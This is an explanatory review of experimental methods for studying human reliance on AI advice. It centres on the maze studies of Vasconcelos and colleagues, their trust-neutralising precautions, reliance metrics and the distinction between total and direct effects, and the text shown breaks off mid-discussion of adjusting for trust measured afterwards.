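# Neutralising trust in human-AI experiments: neutral names, "suggestions", and withheld feedback and accuracy

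## How the use of AI advice is tested, and how trust enters

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. A doctor might see a suggested diagnosis, or a court official might see a forecast of whether a defendant will be arrested again. The person keeps the final say in the hope that the two will do better together than either would alone, but often they do not. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that many studies have found that people with an AI's help do worse than the AI by itself.

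Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments to find out why. Many change one feature of the interface, such as whether the AI's answer comes with an explanation, and observe the effect on people's decisions. But the same change can alter how much people trust the AI, which also affects their decisions. Some experimenters therefore try to keep trust from influencing the result by presenting the AI as plainly as they can.

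### What a participant does

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran a fairly standard version of such an experiment. Their participants worked online through 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, while medical doctors read a patient's age, gender and symptoms and chose among four diagnoses. For each problem, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and then kept or changed their own answer. They then saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Everyone earned a small fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct final answer, which gave them some reason to weigh the advice.

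In most of that study, the researchers simulated the AI advice instead of using a working model. For each problem, their program drew a confidence level between 50% and 95%, then gave the right answer with that probability and a wrong answer otherwise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people sort good AI advice from bad, and counted 15 with real AI systems and 7 with simulated ones.

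Simulating an AI lets researchers control its errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the true exit of a maze and set the AI to be right exactly 80% of the time. This was close to the 83.5% that people working alone had scored in pilot tests. A much more accurate AI would have given everyone a good reason to follow it blindly. But simulation makes an experiment less realistic. Raees and Papangelis doubt that people treat a simulated system quite as they would a real one. They also note that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work.

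Researchers test an interface by randomly assigning participants to different versions of it and comparing the results. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did this with 1,511 people across two experiments. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Everyone saw the same couples and the same AI forecasts, but the explanations differed. One group saw no explanation, another saw which facts affected the AI's forecasts in general, and a third saw which facts affected the forecast for each particular couple. Half of each group also learned afterwards what the couple had done, which made six versions.

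Random assignment spreads AI enthusiasts and sceptics about evenly across the groups, along with differences in skill, patience and everything else people bring with them. If the groups then differ in behaviour by more than chance would explain, the interface must have caused the difference.

### Advice at once, or after a first answer

Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and they used it to study advice between people long before anyone applied it to AI. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) used it in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which box held more dots and how sure they were. They then heard the recorded voice of a virtual adviser and could revise their answer.

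The alternative is to show the case and the advice together and collect a single answer, as the maze experiments did. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used the two-step procedure and 4 used the one-step, with two studies using both.

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice shows what they would have said without it, so researchers can see whether the advice changes their minds. But it also makes people think the case through first, which many users outside a laboratory would never do. How much this matters is unclear. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people judged a defendant's risk of re-arrest. One group saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and the other saw it only after making their own judgement. The two groups were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and think this conclusion should be re-examined.

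### Counting reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the AI's output or moving towards it. Whether that is a good idea depends on whether the output is right. Suppose exit B is the true exit of a maze.

| The AI suggests | The participant picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B (right) | B | Appropriate reliance |
| B (right) | C | Underreliance: rejecting right advice |
| C (wrong) | B | Appropriate: rejecting wrong advice |
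| C (wrong) | C | Overreliance: accepting wrong advice |

Vasconcelos and colleagues report overreliance as a percentage of the cases in which the AI was wrong. In a run of 30 mazes at 80% accuracy, the AI is wrong in six, so a participant who follows the AI in three of them has an overreliance of 50%. Underreliance is likewise a percentage of the cases in which the AI was right. A participant who rejects the AI's wrong suggestion of exit C but picks exit D, which is also wrong, has not overrelied.

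Guessing alone would put these percentages above zero. Someone who guesses blindly among four exits will pick the wrong exit the AI suggested a quarter of the time, or half the time if there are only two exits. This is one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task with four possible answers.

People who think for themselves also agree with the AI by coincidence. Pescetelli and Yeung calculate how often two independent judges agree on a question with two options. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A participant who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time will therefore agree on 62% of cases, even if the participant never looks at the advice. When the AI is wrong, this participant will also be wrong in 30% of cases, and with only two options that means giving the AI's answer. The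 table above would show 30% overreliance for somebody who ignored the AI completely.

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Srinivasan and Thomason use the same definition. It requires people to answer before they see the advice, so researchers who show the advice at once cannot use it. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies judged reliance by the final answer alone, 10 looked at whether people kept or changed a first answer, and 2 used a third scheme. As a result, "overreliance" can mean different things in different papers.

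When the answer is a number, a person can also go part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

For example, a participant might first give a couple a 40% chance of a second date, then see the AI's forecast of 80% and settle on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5, because the participant moved half the distance to the AI's forecast. The weight is 0 if the participant doesn't move and 1 if they fully adopt the advice. It is below 0 if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they go past it.

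The weight of advice can be misleading when the first answer is already close to the advice. A participant who goes from 75 to 85 after advice of 80 scores 2, which suggests very heavy reliance even though the answer moved only ten points. For this reason, Ahn and colleagues dropped every case where the first answer was less than 15 points from the advice, and checked that other cut-offs did not change their results. The measure also does not account for whether the advice was good, so it measures reliance but cannot by itself show overreliance.

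### Trust and reliance

Ahn and colleagues call the weight of advice a measure of "behavioral trust". The phrase is common but a little unfortunate, because they recorded people moving a slider. Trust is something a person thinks or feels, and nobody can observe it directly.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Srinivasan and Thomason call this the most commonly accepted definition. In Lee and See's account, what people believe about a machine shapes their attitude to it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude in this sequence and reliance as the behaviour.

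People who trust an AI more do tend to follow its advice more. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. These gaps are large, but nobody assigned the doctors their level of trust, so other differences may explain part of them. For instance, the doctors who trusted the AI most may also have been the least sure of their own medical judgement.

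Lee and See nevertheless write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they don't particularly trust, and this case matters more for experiments on advice. A tired participant looking for the exit of a big maze may accept the AI's answer without much trust in it, because checking would mean another two minutes of tedious path-tracing. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated aids, describes people who find a task hard and rely on the aid even where they would have judged better alone. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites experiments in which an aid's reliability changed but people's trust in it and dependence on it did not change accordingly.

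Whether people will use an adviser also depends on what it would do for them, not only on their opinion of it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people compare three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which of the three, if any, they would use for new tasks. People turned down all three in 12% of choices when the task was a consultation, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. The advisers were the same in both cases, though the tasks were hypothetical.

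Trust depends partly on the person, since some people are readier than others to trust machines of any kind, and partly on the setting, including the difficulty of the task and what is at stake. The rest comes from experience with the particular system, and this part keeps changing during a session. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes a loop in which people watch how the automation performs, adjust their trust, and rely on it more or less as a result. Pescetelli and Yeung found that volunteers who were never told the right answers still learned which advisers were reliable, apparently by noticing who agreed with them when they felt sure.

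### What this does to a comparison

Suppose a researcher tests whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors in solving mazes. The explanation might be a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the path runs through a wall, people can see that the AI is wrong, which should reduce overreliance. But the highlighting may also make the AI look more competent, even to people who don't trace the path, and people who trust the AI more will accept more of its wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation raises trust. If the two effects cancelled out, the researcher would report that explanations have no effect.

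Random assignment evens out the trust that people bring to the experiment, but not any trust that the explanation creates, because only one group sees the explanation. The effect of that added trust counts if the study is measuring the explanation's whole effect, but not if it is measuring the explanation's effect with trust held fixed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted differences in overreliance to reflect the effort and rewards of checking the AI, so they took four precautions to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the system "the AI" and gave it no human-like features, because these can raise trust. They called its outputs "suggestions" and stressed that participants could reject them, to counter any expectation that a machine should be nearly perfect. During the main part of the experiment, they did not tell participants whether each answer was right, because people react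 strongly to seeing an algorithm make a mistake. They also never stated how accurate the AI was, because that figure can raise or lower trust.

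## The maze experiments and their four precautions

Most earlier experiments had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. Researchers blamed mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people weigh up whether checking the AI is worth the effort and often decide that it isn't. To test this, they needed to keep trust from affecting the results.

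### The cost-benefit hypothesis

On their account, a person looking at an AI's answer can either engage with the task or rely on the AI. Engaging means solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer, which takes time and mental effort but leads to right answers and any rewards for them, such as money. Relying takes almost no time or effort, but the person adopts the AI's mistakes. People lean towards whichever strategy seems to offer more benefit for the effort, often without consciously comparing the two. The idea comes from behavioural economics.

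If this is correct, an explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier studies rarely met that condition. When an AI answers a question about a passage and gives its reasons in prose, reading the reasons takes about as long as reading the passage. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos compares this to a professor who does something complicated and then explains it in a complicated way.

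If the hypothesis is right, explanations should reduce overreliance more when the task is harder or when the explanations take less effort to read. Paying people more for right answers should also reduce overreliance. People should be willing to give up more money for an explanation when the task is hard or the explanation is simple.

### The mazes and the AI

Testing these predictions required a task that researchers could make harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They preregistered two studies, saw no large effect and stopped early without reporting the numbers. The hard version was little more work than the easy one. At least 24 of the 74 people who had the hard version without explanations wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

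Mazes suited the purpose better. A program generated them on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 for the easy, medium and hard conditions. Six online workers first tried the mazes without any AI. The researchers then removed every easy maze that any of the six got wrong and every medium or hard maze that all six got right.

The AI was a script with a prepared answer for each maze. The researchers set its accuracy at 80% to roughly match people's accuracy in the pilots, which averaged 83.5% across all three maze sizes. But given how the researchers picked the mazes, people were probably more accurate than the AI on easy mazes and less accurate on hard ones, which would be a sensible reason to rely on it more as the mazes got larger. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups solving mazes of the same size.

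The main explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Another version gave the same path in words, one per step ("left, up, right, up..."). The explanation traced the true path when the AI was right and always went through a wall when it was wrong. Few real explanations reveal errors this clearly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model.

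The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific and paid $4 for 20 minutes. There were 731 of them over five studies. The sample sizes of the individual studies add up to 1,156, because Studies 2 and 3 reused people from earlier ones:

| Study | What varied | New participants | Total in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size; highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | 340 |
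| 2 | Written or highlighted path | 170 | 340 |
| 3 | How obvious the explanation made an error | 31 | 286 |
| 4 | Bonus for each right answer; highlighted path or no explanation | 114 | 114 |
| 5 | Pay that people gave up for an explanation | 76 | 76 |

Reusing participants saved money but weakened the comparison in Study 2, because people were not randomly assigned to written or highlighted paths. All 170 newcomers received written paths, and the researchers compared them with people who had already seen highlighted paths in Study 1.

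### Practice with feedback, then a test without it

Everyone practised before the test. In Study 1, people in the easy and medium group began with four mazes on their own, two of each size. They then solved ten with the AI, which was wrong on one easy maze and one medium maze. After every practice maze, they learned immediately whether their answer was right.

The test that followed had thirty mazes, six AI errors in random positions and no feedback. Because big mazes take so long, people in the hard group did half as many in each phase: two alone, five with the AI and fifteen in the test. At 80% accuracy, that means one AI error in practice and three in the test.

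In *WebXAII*, Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the procedure of Study 1 to demonstrate their software for running such experiments. In their version, as in the original, the test has the same conditions as practice with the AI, except that participants no longer receive feedback. They had no access to the original mazes, so they made a few of their own.

Vasconcelos and colleagues added the practice phase because people in early pilots behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. They dropped feedback from the test because they did not want participants' opinion of the AI, formed during practice, to change.

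This matters for two of the four precautions. Participants never saw a figure for the AI's accuracy, but those in the easy and medium group had just watched it get eight mazes out of ten right, the same rate as in the test. The researchers withheld feedback because people react strongly to an algorithm's mistakes, but everyone had the chance to see it make at least one during practice. People practised with or without explanations, depending on their group, so some learned about the AI's errors while looking at a path through a wall, while others saw only a wrong exit.

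Even without feedback, some participants could spot the AI's mistakes more easily than others during the test. A participant who noticed a highlighted path crossing a wall knew that the AI had made a mistake, but one without the highlighting had to solve the maze to find that out.

### The reasons for each precaution

Vasconcelos and colleagues say they took these precautions to rule out "individual differences in trust". Random assignment already evens those out, so the precautions are mainly useful for limiting trust that the experiment itself creates.

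They support their choice of the plain name "the AI" with a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir that links human-like presentation to higher trust. Later in the paper they suggest that people may trust a human-like AI to be more accurate than it is, and so expect more benefit from following it. If so, trust is part of what people weigh when they decide whether to check, which makes it hard to separate from costs and benefits.

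The researchers used the word "suggestions" in the hope of countering an expectation known as the perfect automation schema. People who hold it lose a lot of trust after a single error. For the schema, the researchers cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) on human and automated aids in a visual search task. For the word "suggestions", they cite *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* by Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), on whether making people wait for an algorithm's answer helps them judge it. In the questionnaire at the end of the maze studies, however, the researchers asked people how much confidence they had in the AI's "advice".

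To justify withholding feedback, they cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. This reason is separate from keeping judgements steady, but the two are related, because a participant who saw the AI fail on the third test maze might treat the remaining 27 differently.

To justify withholding the accuracy figure, Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly cite Lai and Tan (2019), who studied how people detect deception with an AI's help. They also cite Yin and colleagues (2019), Yu and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020). By their own summary, the findings in this literature are mixed. In some work, any accuracy figure increased trust, while in other work high figures increased it and low ones reduced it.

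An earlier workshop paper on Study 1, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), mentions only the last two precautions. It reports the same number of participants and the same main estimates. The shorter format may explain the omission, since the questionnaire already used the phrase "the AI's suggestions". The workshop paper also includes four wrong AI answers in its measure of overreliance, while the 2023 paper includes six for the easy and medium group.

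Every participant in the five studies got all four precautions, so the results cannot show what effect any of the precautions had.

### How to read the estimates

Vasconcelos and colleagues report their results as differences such as 1.74, without naming the scale. The differences can't be percentage points, because one of the published intervals runs up to 153.76, which is impossible for a difference between two percentages. They are probably log-odds. The appendix to the workshop paper includes a parallel analysis with a "logistic linking function", which gives estimates in log-odds, and its figure for hard mazes (1.68) is close to the published 1.74.

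The odds of overreliance are the probability of accepting a wrong answer divided by the probability of not accepting it. A difference of 1.74 in log-odds multiplies these odds by e^1.74, or about 5.7. The table gives the main comparisons for Studies 1 to 4. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Ratio of odds |
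|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium vs easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| 1 | No explanation vs highlights, easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| 1 | No explanation vs highlights, medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| 1 | No explanation vs highlights, hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| 2 | Written path vs highlights, medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| 2 | Written path vs highlights, hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
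| 3 | No explanation vs path that stops at a wall, hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 28 |
| 3 | Highlights vs path that stops at a wall, hard | 1.48 (−0.49 to 3.60) | 4.4 |
| 4 | Low vs high bonus, hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| 4 | No explanation vs highlights, hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

The intervals are 95% Bayesian credible intervals, which means that, given the model and the data, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Vasconcelos and colleagues count a difference as notable when its interval excludes zero.

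### Study 1: maze size

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes. For a typical participant and a typical hard maze, the coefficients in the workshop paper imply overreliance of roughly 67% without an explanation and roughly 27% with one. In an exploratory analysis, people with highlights also solved more of the hard mazes correctly.

In easy mazes the same conversion gives about 0.3% with or without highlights. (The appendix labels the larger mazes in this model "hard" but apparently means the medium ones.) Almost nobody accepted a wrong answer on an easy maze, so explanations had little overreliance to reduce. This fits the cost-benefit account, because solving a small maze takes little effort, but it also makes it hard to test whether explanations work on easy mazes. The interval is also wide enough to include a large effect in either direction, so "no detectable difference"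 is a more accurate description than the paper's conclusion that overreliance was the same.

Medium mazes fall in between, at roughly 20% without highlights and 9% with them. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction but did not find a notable one, and they suggest that the mazes may not have been hard enough. The data are still compatible with a sizeable effect, since the interval for medium mazes includes 1.74, the estimate for hard ones.

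They analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and did not test directly whether explanations helped more there than in medium mazes. If the groups are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a gap between the two effects of about 0.8, with a margin of about 1.5 either way. So there is good evidence that highlights reduce overreliance in hard mazes, but only weak evidence that they reduce it more there than in medium mazes.

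They also tested whether people who enjoy hard thinking respond differently to explanations in hard mazes, and found no difference (0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49).

Because participants gave only one answer per maze, some of the measured overreliance may be coincidence. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) raises this objection to several studies, including the maze experiments. If people working alone are wrong 16.5% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong exits, they will match the AI's wrong answer in 5.5% of cases. The rate would be higher for hard mazes, but even someone who always chose a wrong exit at random would match the AI's only a third of the time. Coincidence alone is therefore unlikely to explain the measured overreliance of 67%.

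### Studies 2 and 3: easier and harder explanations

In both medium and hard mazes, people overrelied more when they got the path in words, which took more work to use, than when they saw the same path highlighted.

An exploratory comparison from Study 2 bears more directly on trust. If simply having an explanation made people trust the AI more, participants given written paths should have accepted more wrong answers than those given no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference at any maze size, and interpret this as a sign that the written explanations did not act as an extra signal to trust the AI. The estimates from Study 3 imply a gap of only about 0.13 in hard mazes. This is useful evidence, but a written path might have raised some people's trust while helping others catch errors, and these effects could cancel out.

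Study 3 was designed to find the point at which overreliance disappears. In one new version, the highlighting stopped where the AI's path hit a wall. In another, it continued in blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The log-odds of zero are infinitely negative, so the size of the model's estimated difference from no explanation (41.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8) means very little. The study was exploratory and small, with 16 people in the other new group, but it suggests that people rarely follow an AI once they can plainly see it is wrong. Partial explanations also reduced overreliance in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which used a similar task of finding the shortest route through a network.

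### Studies 4 and 5: money

In Study 4, participants earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They overrelied less in the 50-cent half. The AI and its presentation were the same in both halves, so trust is less likely to account for this result than for a difference between explanations. Highlights reduced overreliance in this study too, and by more than in Study 1.

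Study 5 measured how much people would pay for explanations. In repeated choices, they could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice until people were close to indifferent between the two options. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one (10 to 28). A hundred credits were worth at most ten cents, so the sums were tiny.

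### What the pilots showed, and the missing trust scores

The maze project's only direct evidence on the precautions is a short passage near the end of the 2023 paper. During pilots, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that small changes to the interface affected the results. The changes they list are showing a progress bar, showing the total number of questions, naming the AI, telling people which answers were correct, and stating the AI's accuracy. For each, they then chose the setting that seemed most "neutral".

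Of the four precautions, only calling the outputs "suggestions" is missing from that list. The passage gives no numbers, so we can't tell how large the changes were, or even whether a name made people rely on the AI more or less. An interface can also change behaviour for reasons that may have little to do with trust. For example, someone who sees from the progress bar that 25 mazes remain may decide to hurry.

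Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that they do not address how explanations affect trust, and that measuring or changing trust was outside the paper's scope. They note that earlier studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust. In one study they cite, explanations with no real information increased trust nearly as much as genuine ones.

Yet Vasconcelos and colleagues did ask participants about trust. After the test, people rated six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". They also estimated the AI's accuracy on a slider from 0 to 100%. Comparing the answers between groups would have been a manipulation check, to test whether the precautions had kept trust equal between people who saw explanations and people who did not. The appendices to both the workshop paper and the 2023 paper print the questions, but neither paper reports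 the answers.

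## What holding trust steady can isolate

Random assignment already balances individual differences in trust, apart from chance differences, so Vasconcelos and colleagues did not need their four precautions for that purpose. Neutral design might still make the results less noisy, or keep reliance away from the extremes, where an effect could not show. It might also stop the interface itself from changing people's trust, which random assignment cannot do. This last benefit matters most for interpreting the maze results, and it depends on the difference between a total effect and a direct effect.

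### Total and direct effects

The total effect of an explanation is the whole difference it makes to reliance, including any part that works by changing trust. The direct effect is the difference it would make if trust stayed at a fixed level.

Statisticians define both by comparing what the same person would do under different conditions. X is 1 if a participant sees an explanation and 0 if not. T(x) is the trust the participant would have in condition x, and R(x, t) is how much they would rely on the AI in condition x if their trust were at level t. E is the average over all participants.

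Total effect = E[R(1, T(1)) − R(0, T(0))]

Direct effect at trust level t = E[R(1, t) − R(0, t)]

The total effect of an explanation includes any effect it has through trust, while the direct effect holds trust the same with and without the explanation. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) calls this the controlled direct effect. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) uses a slightly different version, which keeps each person's trust at the level it would naturally have in one of the two conditions. Randomly assigning explanations is enough to estimate the total effect but not the direct effect, because the experiment does not also assign trust.

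A small model with invented numbers shows the difference:

R = 0.10 + 0.60T − 0.15X

Here R is overreliance and T is trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Overreliance rises with trust. An explanation reduces overreliance by 0.15 at any level of trust, but suppose it also raises average trust from 0.5 to 0.6.

Without an explanation: R = 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.40

With an explanation: R = 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.31

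The total effect is −0.09 and the direct effect is −0.15. The explanation helps people catch errors, but the extra trust cancels 0.06 of the benefit. If the explanation raised trust by 0.25 instead of 0.1, the extra trust would cancel the whole benefit, and an experiment would find no total effect. Imai and colleagues warn that a total effect near zero can hide two larger effects in opposite directions.

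Now suppose that a plainer presentation lowers trust by 0.2 in both groups, to 0.3 without an explanation and 0.4 with one. Overreliance falls to 0.28 and 0.19. The explanation still raises trust by 0.1, so the total effect is still −0.09, and the experiment is no closer to isolating the direct effect.

### Removing, equalising and fixing trust

An explanation may also help trusting people more than sceptical ones, since trusting people accept more wrong answers and so have more errors left to catch. An extra term in the model allows for this:

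R = 0.10 + 0.60T − 0.15X − 0.20XT

The direct effect at trust level t is now −0.15 − 0.20t, which is −0.21 at a trust level of 0.3, −0.25 at 0.5 and −0.31 at 0.8. A researcher who wants to hold trust at a "neutral" level therefore has to say what that level is. A plain name doesn't fix it, because people already have some degree of trust in anything called "the AI".

Researchers can mean several things by neutralising trust. They may remove a cue that affects it, such as a human name, which changes how much people trust the AI but does not bring trust to zero. They may equalise average trust between the two groups. Random assignment does this before the explanation appears, but the averages can differ afterwards. Or they may fix trust at a chosen level that the explanation cannot change, as the definition of a direct effect requires. The table shows what each approach would find in the two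 models.

| Approach | Trust without / with explanation | Effect in the simple model | Effect with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise trust at the start by random assignment | 0.5 / 0.6 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Also remove a cue that had raised trust by 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Fix trust at 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Fix trust at 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.21 |

With the extra term, the total effect when trust starts at 0.5 and the direct effect with trust fixed at 0.3 are both −0.21. A researcher who ran both experiments might therefore miss that trust plays a part. The rise in trust from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.04 to overreliance among people who see explanations, but the direct effect is also 0.04 more negative at a trust of 0.5 than at 0.3, so the two differences cancel. Acharya and colleagues show that the gap between a total and a direct effect always combines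 these two differences, and that comparing the two experiments cannot separate them.

### Noise, floors and ceilings

Differences in trust between participants make any effect harder to see, even when random assignment has balanced them. Suppose trust has a standard deviation of 0.2, which in the simple model adds variation of 0.12 to overreliance. If everything else adds 0.16, the overall standard deviation is √(0.12² + 0.16²), or 0.20. Removing the variation in trust would reduce this to 0.16, so the researcher could get equally precise results with 36% fewer participants.

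Neutral design may not remove much of this variation. A human name shown to every participant adds variation only if participants react to it differently. Leaving information out could even increase the variation. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that people fill in the missing details of a scenario in their own ways. Without an accuracy figure, one participant may imagine an AI that is nearly always right, while another may imagine one that guesses.

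Researchers have more dependable ways to reduce this noise. They can compare each participant with themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this by paying the same people a low bonus in one half of the test and a high bonus in the other. Researchers can also measure people's trust in AI before the experiment and adjust for it, which is safe because the interface cannot have affected that measurement.

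Trust can also push reliance so high or so low that an explanation has little room to change it. In hard mazes, highlighted paths reduced overreliance from roughly 67% to 27%, a difference of 1.74 in log-odds. If participants had been sceptical enough to accept only 5% of wrong answers without the highlighting, the same difference in log-odds would have reduced that to about 0.9%, a drop of four percentage points instead of forty. There would then have been very few accepted errors to compare. If they had started at 98%, the drop would have been about eight points.

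The simple model does not include these limits, so at zero trust it predicts an impossible overreliance of −5% with an explanation. Near a floor or ceiling, lowering everyone's trust can change the size of an effect in percentage points even if the explanation works the same way.

Whether neutral design helps depends on how much people would otherwise rely on the AI. Dropping a name that makes people accept everything could bring reliance down from its maximum, but stressing that people can reject the AI's suggestions could push it towards zero. In the easy mazes, people accepted almost none of the AI's wrong answers despite all four precautions, probably because they could solve the mazes themselves.

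### When the interface changes what people believe

Even if reliance is in a useful range, the explanation may raise or lower trust. Political scientists face a similar problem in surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. For example, a survey might ask whether people would support attacking a country that is building nuclear weapons, and call the country a democracy in only one version. People who read that version may also imagine that the country is richer, or an ally of the United States. If they then oppose an attack, the researcher can't tell whether democracy itself was the reason.

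Dafoe and colleagues call two versions information equivalent if changing the detail leaves these background beliefs alone. If B(z) is what a person would believe about the background after reading version z, the condition is:

B(1) = B(0) for every participant

For an experiment on explanations, the corresponding condition is T(1) = T(0), meaning each person would trust the AI equally with or without the explanation. None of the total effect would then work through trust. Dafoe and colleagues found that only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness that background beliefs might shift.

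The researchers tested several remedies on 3,080 Americans, using the nuclear weapons scenario. After people read it, they were asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its wealth, religion and trade with the United States. With a bare description, all ten background beliefs measured differed between the democratic and non-democratic versions. Telling people that the situation was general, not about a specific country in the news, did not help. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but large differences remained on others, such as religion and oil reserves.

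The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the type of government. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, while in the other the president survives and the country stays a democracy. This greatly reduced the differences in most background beliefs. But every design led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. A failure of information equivalence therefore doesn't always overturn a result.

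A plain AI interface is a little like the bare description in that it gives people few clues about the system, so they may read more into the clues they get. For example, they could reasonably guess that an AI showing its path is better made than one that only names an exit.

To reduce this, researchers could tell everyone that the AI can produce explanations and that a random draw decides who sees them. Participants could then infer nothing about the system's quality from being shown an explanation, although the explanation itself could still impress them. The draw might also work imperfectly. Dafoe and colleagues describe an experiment on whether subsidised childcare makes employees more willing to accept a promotion. Assigning childcare places by lottery reduced the difference between winners' and losers' beliefs about the firm but did not eliminate it, possibly because winners assumed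 the firm had offered many places.

Withholding information can also determine which effect an experiment measures. Acharya and colleagues show that if researchers say nothing about an intermediate factor, people form their own beliefs about it, and the experiment estimates the treatment's total effect. If researchers tell both groups the same thing about the factor and people believe it, the experiment estimates the treatment's direct effect with the factor fixed at the stated level.

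Their example is a survey of 1,650 people about nominees to the US Supreme Court. About half the respondents saw profiles that named the nominee's party, and half saw profiles that did not. Among the 583 Democrats, black nominees had an advantage over white ones when the profile left out the party. The advantage was smaller when the profile named the party, which suggests that some respondents had been guessing the party from the nominee's race.

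By the same reasoning, a study that withholds an AI's accuracy lets people form their own estimate, which an explanation can change. The study therefore measures the explanation's total effect, including any effect through trust. Giving everyone an accuracy figure would bring the result closer to the direct effect only if the figure held their trust steady. If people partly ignored the figure, the result would generally stay too close to the total effect.

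### Adjusting for trust measured afterwards

Researchers could also ask people, after they have used the AI, how much they trust it, and then compare those who gave the same answer. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, warn that controlling for a step between cause and effect in this way can bias estimates.

Suppose people who find mazes hard trust the AI more and also accept more wrong answers for reasons unrelated to trust, such as getting lost when they try to check. If someone finds mazes harder than average by an amount u, their trust is higher by u, and their overreliance is higher by 0.5u on top of the effect of their extra trust.

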